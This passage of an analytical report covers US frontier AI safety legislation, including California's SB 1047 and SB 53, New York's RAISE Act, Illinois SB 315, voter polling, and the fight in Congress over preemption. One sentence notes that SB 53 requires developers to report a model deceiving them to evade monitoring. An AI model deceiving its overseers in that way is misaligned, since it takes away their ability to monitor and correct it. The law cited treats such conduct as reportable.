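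Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for moving an issue into a policy field where the parties fight less. The facial recognition bill, for example, combined policing with education. The same tactic could probably help a frontier AI bill, because neither party has a long-standing position on AI-assisted biological weapons, whereas both have one on racial discrimination.

They also warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may vote for a notice requirement as a first step, while Republicans vote for it to head off anything stronger. In that case, a transparency mandate could pass easily, but a later audit bill could split the same legislators. The four cases can't settle this, since all four bills became law and none dealt with frontier models.

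Agreement has become harder since 2022, as AI developers lobby in a more coordinated way and debates have moved from vague risks to specific rules. Carvão and colleagues noticed that Republicans had come to prefer the word "guardrails" to "safety". Denford, Dawson and colleagues found in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026) that younger, wealthier, Democratic-leaning states were leading on AI legislation.

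### What stories and expert information can do

Advocates on both sides assume that the right message will win a legislator over. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested part of this assumption in late 2021 by working with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, expert information or basic background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics, and all invited the legislator to a webinar.

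*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes one of the stories, about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. They consider the two equally effective because the difference is so small. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition, regardless of party.

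These are relative increases. If 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the background email, a 34% increase would mean about 13 responding to a story. Offices responded more often in states with more professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

The experiment shows that a story can get a legislator's attention as effectively as a fact sheet. It doesn't show that either changed anyone's opinion. Clicking a link doesn't commit a legislator to anything, someone preparing to fight an AI bill might also attend the webinar, and the emails didn't ask for support for any particular bill.

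Tracking legislators' positions on actual bills would be a better test of persuasion. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, did this in a Southern state legislature, though not for AI. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random, to see how the information changed their positions. A similar experiment on an AI audit bill would be far more useful than another study that counts clicks.

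### What voters want

American voters favour binding rules by much wider margins than state legislators did in 2021. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports one of 1,690 adults from the following week. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February and March.

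| Poll | Question | For stricter rules | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review? | 65% | 22% |
| AI Policy Institute | Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Verasight | Support or oppose independent review before deployment? | 89% | 11% |
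| Verasight | Support or oppose federal authority to block a risky system? | 80% | About 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Has government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | 65% | 8% |

Much of the variation comes from the answers pollsters offered. Verasight did not let people say they were unsure about these proposals, so anyone with a vague preference for safety counted as a supporter. The AI Policy Institute did allow unsure answers, but its 78% to 8% result came from a question with an unappealing alternative, in which AI companies faced no regulation and users bore all responsibility for illegal activity.

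The 65% to 22% result is the most useful because it directly compares support for a binding rule and a voluntary one. Support for the binding rule was lower among voters under 35, only 50% of whom chose required review. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, so its margin of error of about four points probably understates the uncertainty.

Voters also seem less worried than Congress about slowing AI development. A 2025 Gallup poll, cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), found that 80% of adults wanted government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

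An organised campaign might reduce these majorities. A February 2024 survey, described in The Fulcrum, presented 3,610 registered voters with arguments for and against several AI proposals. Majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including that regulation would stifle innovation, though larger majorities found the supporting arguments convincing.

The partisan gap among voters depends heavily on the question. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to favour mandatory testing before release, at 72% each. But 77% of Democrats told Annenberg that government had done too little on AI, compared with 53% of Republicans. Answering that question partly means judging the Trump administration, so some Republicans who would welcome a testing law may have been reluctant to criticise the president.

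Preemption is much less popular with voters than with congressional staff. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, while 37% of aides wanted only the federal government to regulate it. The questions differed in wording, but aides also have more reason than voters to favour a system that puts Congress in charge.

### Why majority support may not move a legislator

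A legislator who opposes a popular measure loses only the voters who care enough about it to vote differently. If a senator's constituents favoured mandatory testing by 71% to 13%, but only 2% of them would change their vote over the issue and the rest voted on prices, immigration or party loyalty, the senator could oppose testing and lose few votes. A company or campaign group willing to spend heavily on the race could easily affect the result more than those voters.

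Legislators also don't listen to all constituents equally. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) describes a study of state legislators, not about AI, which found that politically engaged partisans in their states have more influence on their agendas. Mild support from the whole electorate may therefore influence legislators less than strong feelings among their party's most active members.

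*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) found that the public led policymakers' attention to AI in general, but not to its ethical implications. Voters may therefore be able to get AI onto the agenda but have little say over which of its problems legislators take up.

Voters gave AI more weight in 2026. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, 40% of registered voters considered it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% considered it very urgent. But people can easily call an issue urgent when a poll doesn't make them rank it against others. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue than it was in June.

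PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that in the AP Voter Poll for the November midterm elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. If each voter named one issue, only about three in ten chose anything else, including immigration, health care and AI. Given those figures, a legislator would have little reason to fear losing a seat over AI safety testing.

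AI may have influenced some of the voters who named the economy. Annenberg found that 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or working hours to AI, and that 49% of adults opposed new data centres in their area while 21% supported them. A candidate can respond to these concerns by promising retraining or opposing a data centre, without taking a position on whether frontier developers should have to test their models.

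## Which provisions survived in state laws

Bills are better evidence than surveys of what can pass, because legislators and governors have to accept or reject exact wording while companies lobby them over it. For frontier AI, the record begins with SB 1047, a strict California bill that failed in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws that reuse parts of it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

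State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modified versions of those models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposed duties on developers before they began training a model. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It had to be able to shut the model down promptly, which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control, but not copies controlled by others. It also had to publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had complied.

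The bill required a developer to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It prohibited release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. This prohibition was the bill's strictest provision and amounted to a loose performance standard. The bill didn't say how much risk was unreasonable, so a court would have had to decide. The court could compare the developer's safety protocol with those of its rivals when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

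Developers would also have needed an independent audit every year from 2026, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations on which models the law covered.

SB 1047 also imposed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the provider had to identify the customer, assess whether it planned to train one, and be able to cut off its access. Providers could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation.

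Developers faced much larger fines, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could also sue for damages or ask a court to order the developer to stop.

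California's legislature passed SB 1047 easily. The Senate voted 32–1 in May 2024, according to California Compute, and the Assembly voted 41–9 on August 28, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Supporters of SB 1047 included Yoshua Bengio, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The three advocacy groups jointly protested the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). A California State Assembly analysis of the bill opened with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who complained that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks.

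OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub. The bill was strict even by European standards. Experts told CSIS that committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome, and the negotiators of the EU's AI Act never considered mandatory shutdown or duties for computing providers.

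### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, and he argued that this could give the public a false sense of security because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

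Newsom didn't reject regulation in general. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in addressing national security risks. He had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month. But near the start of his veto message, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was presumably also considering the industry's future in the state.

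Newsom's objection to size thresholds is hard to reconcile with his decision a year later to sign SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and applied its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Trade groups complained that the revenue threshold left out dangerous models from small companies, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The working group that Newsom convened after the veto had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size.

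Newsom may have thought that a crude threshold matters less when the duties it triggers are light. The working group's report, published in June 2025, also gave him some of the evidence he had asked for. Even so, the bill he signed differs most from the one he vetoed in what it requires developers to do.

### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act became milder

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and the Senate passed an early version 37–0 in May. The Assembly later added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), so the May vote is weak evidence of support for the final law. In September, the final vote was 45–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate (LegiScan's *CA SB53*, 2025, for the Senate vote).

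Legislators weakened the bill shortly before those votes to answer its opponents. According to the California State Assembly, they dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. They also let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally, instead of publishing them.

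Three trade groups asked for more changes. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. Anthropic supported the bill and contrasted it with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In a New York State Senate press release, the bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, cited OpenAI's warning that its latest model could help experts plan how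 to reproduce a known biological threat. An AI industry super PAC later spent money to defeat Bores.

Governor Kathy Hochul then used a New York procedure called chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders and signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second bill containing the changes. No law requires the legislature to pass the second bill, but it always has. Hochul has used the procedure on about one in seven of the bills sent to her.

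Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the tech industry lobbied against it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that her December signature depended on an agreement to amend it. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article, removing the release ban and lowering the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a new revenue test for large developers.

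The legislatures of California and New York both passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and the governor stopped it in each state. This suggests that legislators may not be the main obstacle to mandates. However, a legislator risks little by voting for a strict bill if the governor is likely to veto or soften it.

### What was kept, softened or removed

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws. The table compares all three laws with SB 1047.

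| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Softened: company describes and follows its own approach | Softened to match California | Same as California |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | Removed | Passed in 2025, removed in 2026 | None |
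| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Softened: 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Accounts differ: 15 days or 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Softened: employees responsible for safety risks | In an early version, then removed | Kept, with stronger internal reporting |
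| Third-party audits | Every year from 2026 | In a draft from 2030, then removed | In an early version, then removed | Kept: every year from 2028 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Removed | None | None |
| Duties for computing providers | Yes | Removed | None | None |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Financial threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Changed from training cost to revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
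| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | Cut from $10 million, then $30 million, to $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a model that could help make a biological weapon, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under that heading until someone was hurt.

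SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The requirement applies even if no one has been hurt. SB 1047 had no specific category for deception, though its wording about a model acting on its own might have covered many of the same cases.

Sources disagree on the deadline in Illinois. CSIS gives 15 days, while Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* gives 72 hours.

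Sources also disagree about whistleblower protection in New York. The California State Assembly's comparison describes the RAISE Act as protecting employees and contractors, with fines of $10,000 per violation. But the version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that passed in June 2025 has no section on whistleblowers, and CSIS lists the protection as removed. The California analysts probably used an earlier draft.

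The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above it in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too few, since Anthropic told California legislators that the bill would govern developers like itself. SB 53 also counts computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, which is hard for outsiders to estimate.

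Besides these four bills, the CSIS study covered bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine frameworks call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. None of the newer state bills includes a shutdown requirement. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because once California had enacted a mild law, New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it.

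### Why Illinois enacted audits when California and New York did not

California's legislators dropped the bill's audit requirement to address opponents' objections, according to the California State Assembly. A shortage of auditors was probably not the main reason, because the draft gave auditing firms more than four years to prepare, while Illinois allowed about 18 months.

By the time Illinois acted, some companies had changed their positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but according to Particle News, both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. Trade groups still criticised it, warning about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work. The California State Assembly's lists of supporters and opponents of SB 53 included only one frontier developer, Anthropic, and nearly all the organised opposition came from business and trade groups. Anthropic's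 letter addressed a version of the bill that had no audits, so it isn't evidence that the company wanted audits removed.

Illinois legislators also amended their bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. They also moved a start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to AnIntent (2026), which cites NBC News.

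The Illinois audit is also less threatening to developers than the one in SB 1047. California's auditors would have checked compliance with every duty in the bill, including the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, under rules written by a state agency. In Illinois, the auditor mostly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. A company that already does so has little to fear from the audit and may want auditors to catch competitors that don't.

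By 2026 Illinois could also copy most of its text from two existing laws, which left less to argue about. But New York could copy California's law when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 and still didn't require audits, so having a law to copy was evidently not enough to produce an audit requirement.

Between New York's amendments and the Illinois vote, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and restricted access to it. CSIS says this greatly increased White House concern about frontier AI. It may have done the same in Springfield, although none of the accounts of the Illinois bill mentions it.

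Pritzker probably also had less to lose than Newsom, since far fewer AI companies are based in Illinois. Three states are too few to show how much each factor contributed. Company support seems the most important to me, because CSIS attributes the removal of audits elsewhere to industry opposition. Michigan will be a useful test because its pending bill, H.B. 4668, also requires audits, which CSIS thinks legislators may still soften or remove.

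### A duty to publish a plan and a duty to be safe

All three state laws are binding in the sense that a company can be fined for breaking them. California's law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to withhold any model that gives amateurs substantial help with biological weapons. If the developer releases such a model, it violates SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. But if it first rewrites the framework to allow release with extra monitoring, it has followed its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Journalists and customers might object, but SB 53 doesn't allow the state to reject the change on the grounds that it makes the model less safe.

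Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, a developer couldn't have made the release legal by rewriting its own document, because the statute itself banned unreasonable risk. Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended act makes "due care" an obligation. SB 53 mentions it only in the introductory findings, where the legislature observes that collective safety will depend partly on it, and New York's amended act has nearly the same sentence.

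CSIS uses Mythos to illustrate the gap. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the general public, but CSIS says that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have chosen differently. The claim about authority is slightly too strong, given the June 2026 export control directive on the same model, but it is correct about the state laws.

### How the fines compare with revenue

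The laws' main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table compares the maximum fine for one violation with the revenue of a company just above that threshold and of a hypothetical company with $10 billion.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine for one violation | Share of $500 million | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
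| New York (amended) and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| New York as passed in 2025, repeat violation | $30 million | 6% | 0.3% |
| SB 1047, repeat violation, model with $100 million in computing costs | $30 million | 6% | 0.3% |
| SB 1047, repeat violation, model with $1 billion in computing costs | $300 million | 60% | 3% |

California's maximum fine is $1 million. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. If it skipped a promised test to release a model a week early, and this raised that week's revenue by 1%, it would gain about $1.9 million, nearly twice the maximum fine.

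Fines apply per violation, so they can add up, and a public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine. But the state has to find the violation first. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff for this work and said it couldn't do it without extra funding.

The loss of other remedies may matter more than the smaller fines. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer from breaking the law. SB 53's section on penalties provides only for fines, which a company can treat as a cost of doing business.

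### First step or existing practice

Supporters of the narrow laws can argue that these laws are the realistic route to stronger ones. Illinois added audits to California's template less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the law's findings, the legislature says that smaller developers may need regulating in future, and from January 2027 state officials must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The incident reports should provide some of the evidence that Newsom found lacking in 2024.

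New York went further than California in one respect. The amended act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may be able to make some requirements stricter without another legislative vote.

A less flattering interpretation is that legislators wrote into law what the companies already did. SB 53's supporters made this point in its favour. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told senators that its requirements were minimal compared with companies' voluntary practices, and Anthropic wrote that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. On this view, mild laws can also hold back stronger ones, as New York's retreat to the California model suggests. SB 53 also prevents California's cities and counties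 from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and Illinois reserves AI regulation to the state.

Writing existing practice into law still has some value. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition could give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer drop its framework. The benefit depends on whether companies would have kept their promises without the law, and on how much of a framework they can rewrite before anyone objects.

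So far, the optimistic reading fits the rules on checking companies better than the rules on safety itself. An audit requirement was part of a failed bill in 2024 and became law in 2026, with the support of two leading developers. The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models passed two legislatures, but no state has enacted it and kept it. Illinois did not include such a ban in its bill. If states keep strengthening these laws, the easiest next step is probably for California or New York to require audits too, unless Congress overrides state law first.

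## Why Congress has passed no binding AI safety law

Congress could override the state laws or build on them, but by early December 2026 it had done neither. Members have introduced many AI bills, some stricter than anything a state has enacted, but very few have come to a vote.

### Where a federal bill can die

After a member introduces a bill, the House or Senate refers it to one or more committees. A committee can hold hearings on the bill, amend it in a session called a markup, and send it to the full chamber. It can also ignore the bill, which lets members avoid voting against a popular idea.

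A bill that gets out of committee needs time on the floor. The Speaker largely controls the schedule in the House, and the majority leader controls it in the Senate. Opponents in the Senate can usually prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so a party with 53 seats needs at least seven votes from outside the party. Both chambers must also pass identical text.

The president can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators.

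Leaders have two ways around some of these obstacles. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions must mainly concern taxes and spending. Members can also attach a proposal to a bill that Congress must pass every year, such as the defence policy bill.

Most bills fail, whatever their subject. *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024) counted a House bill as successful if it passed just the House, partly because so few bills become law. The failure of most AI bills therefore isn't evidence that Congress is especially hostile to AI regulation.

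### What happened to 150 AI bills

*From Proposals to Enactment*, by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, covers 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025. Three of them passed, and none of those three was about AI safety.

| Outcome | Bills |
|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Expired without action | 14 |
| Placed on a calendar but not taken up | 13 |
| Passed | 3 |
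| Voted down | 1 |
| Total of these categories | 146 |

The 89 stalled bills are 59% of the 150, so most AI bills clearly end in committee. The study's main statistic is less reliable. It reports an "action rate", the share of bills that Congress either passed or voted down, of 4.23%, compared with 6.25% for all federal bills. But four bills out of 150 is 2.67%. No whole number of bills out of 150 comes to 4.23%, and the four bills missing from the categories don't explain the discrepancy. *Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, a later position paper, repeats the 4.23% figure.

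The comparison with other bills is also flawed because it includes AI bills that still had time to pass. The Congress that began in January 2025 lasts until January 2027, so its AI bills were at most eight months old when the data ended. A count of separate bills can also miss AI provisions that Congress puts in larger bills.

Khan and colleagues also say they found statistically significant evidence that bills with more sponsors are more likely to stall. The p-value is 0.027, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But they tested 12 possible predictors, and with that many tests the chance of at least one false positive is nearly 50% if the tests are independent. They say they therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The corrected threshold is about 0.004, and the sponsor result's p-value is well above it, so the result is not statistically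 significant after the correction.

The published p-values are very unlikely to include the correction already. The correction multiplies each value by 12, up to a maximum of 1, so several of the 12 corrected values would probably be 1, but the largest published value is 0.83. This evidence therefore gives a representative with an AI safety bill no reason to turn co-sponsors away.

*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a larger study by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, examined 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026. They found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, and that bipartisan support was the decisive factor in whether a bill became law. They also found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. State bills also face committees and vetoes, but most state senates have no equivalent of the 60-vote rule, and one party often controls the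 whole state government.

Federal procedure can't fully explain the lack of a binding AI safety law, because some AI bills do get through it. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people responsible, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Hardly anyone defends those people, but frontier safety bills have organised opponents, and even their supporters disagree about what should happen to state law.

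### How the fight over preemption developed

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium on state AI regulation at a hearing in May 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", according to PBS. Supporters of the moratorium also argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China catch up.

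Cruz put the moratorium into that summer's budget reconciliation bill. Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025) reports that states that regulated AI would lose access to a $42 billion broadband fund. Tying the moratorium to federal money also helped it look like a budget measure.

Republicans and Democrats both opposed the moratorium. CFO Dive reported that 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that shortened it from ten years to five and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, still called the compromise a "giveaway to tech companies" in a committee statement.

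Blackburn then abandoned the deal, telling Axios (2025) that it could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She didn't object to preemption in principle but wanted Congress to pass child safety and privacy laws first. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

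The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision once he had lost. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Still, a Republican Congress couldn't preempt state laws without a federal replacement, even when it needed only a simple majority.

Republicans had practical reasons to protect state laws. Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI bills that governors signed in 2025, 136 of them in states that Trump had won. Curl and Rozenshtein counted fewer, almost 150, presumably because their definition differs. The federation opposes preemption, but its figures explain why a Republican governor might too.

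Trump next tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some broadband funds. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws in 2026. In the order, Trump also asked White House advisers to recommend a federal statute.

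In those recommendations, released in March 2026, the White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens" and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Biometric Update. States would keep general laws against fraud and laws to protect children and consumers. They could also decide where data centres went and how their own agencies used AI. But they couldn't regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". That would rule out laws like California's SB 53. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* noted that there was still no federal AI law to replace the state ones.

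### Why preemption divides people who want federal rules

Part of the case for preemption is that a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous in Ohio as in California, and the federal government has the weapons scientists and classified intelligence to assess it. Preemption is also the main thing supporters of a mandate can offer the industry and many Republicans in return for backing one. Without it, a developer would have to follow the federal law as well as all the state laws.

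Many safety advocates consider that a bad trade. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that wants AI regulation. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), he responded to a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. He called preemption a "generational mistake" and complained that the draft turned the existing minimum into a maximum. ARI also ran advertisements in Massachusetts against a ban on state AI laws.

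Illinois's experience supports Carson's argument. If Congress had blocked state frontier laws in 2025, Illinois couldn't have required independent audits a year later. A federal law that preempted the states would also be hard to strengthen, because any amendment would have to clear the same committees and 60-vote threshold. A three-year expiry date helps, but AI can change a lot in that time.

The state laws that advocates are defending from federal preemption are fairly mild. A federal law that required audits and let the government stop dangerous models would do more than California's SB 53 does now. The harm from preemption therefore depends on whether states would soon have passed stricter laws. Illinois's example suggests that states might go further on audits, but there is less sign that they would set performance standards.

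Each concession also tends to lose votes on the other side. Broader preemption attracts Republicans but drives away safety groups and many Democrats, while narrower preemption does the reverse. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the Obernolte-Trahan draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

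### What the 2026 proposals would require

Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. It proposed requiring companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. It also proposed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the sponsors thought a law would last only if the parties cooperated.

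LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but recommended against passing it. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors moved in that direction in July, when they turned the frontier safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

The new bill would create three tiers of developer. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Companies that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had more than $50 million in revenue, would need a safety framework and an annual compliance audit. Companies with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would have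 to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether their safeguards were good enough.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the closest thing in the bill to a performance standard, but it is loose because a developer can always claim enormous benefits. The outside organisation would have to alert the government within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary includes no equivalent duty for less urgent shortcomings.

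The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. A developer could challenge an order, and the secretary would have to justify it. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day.

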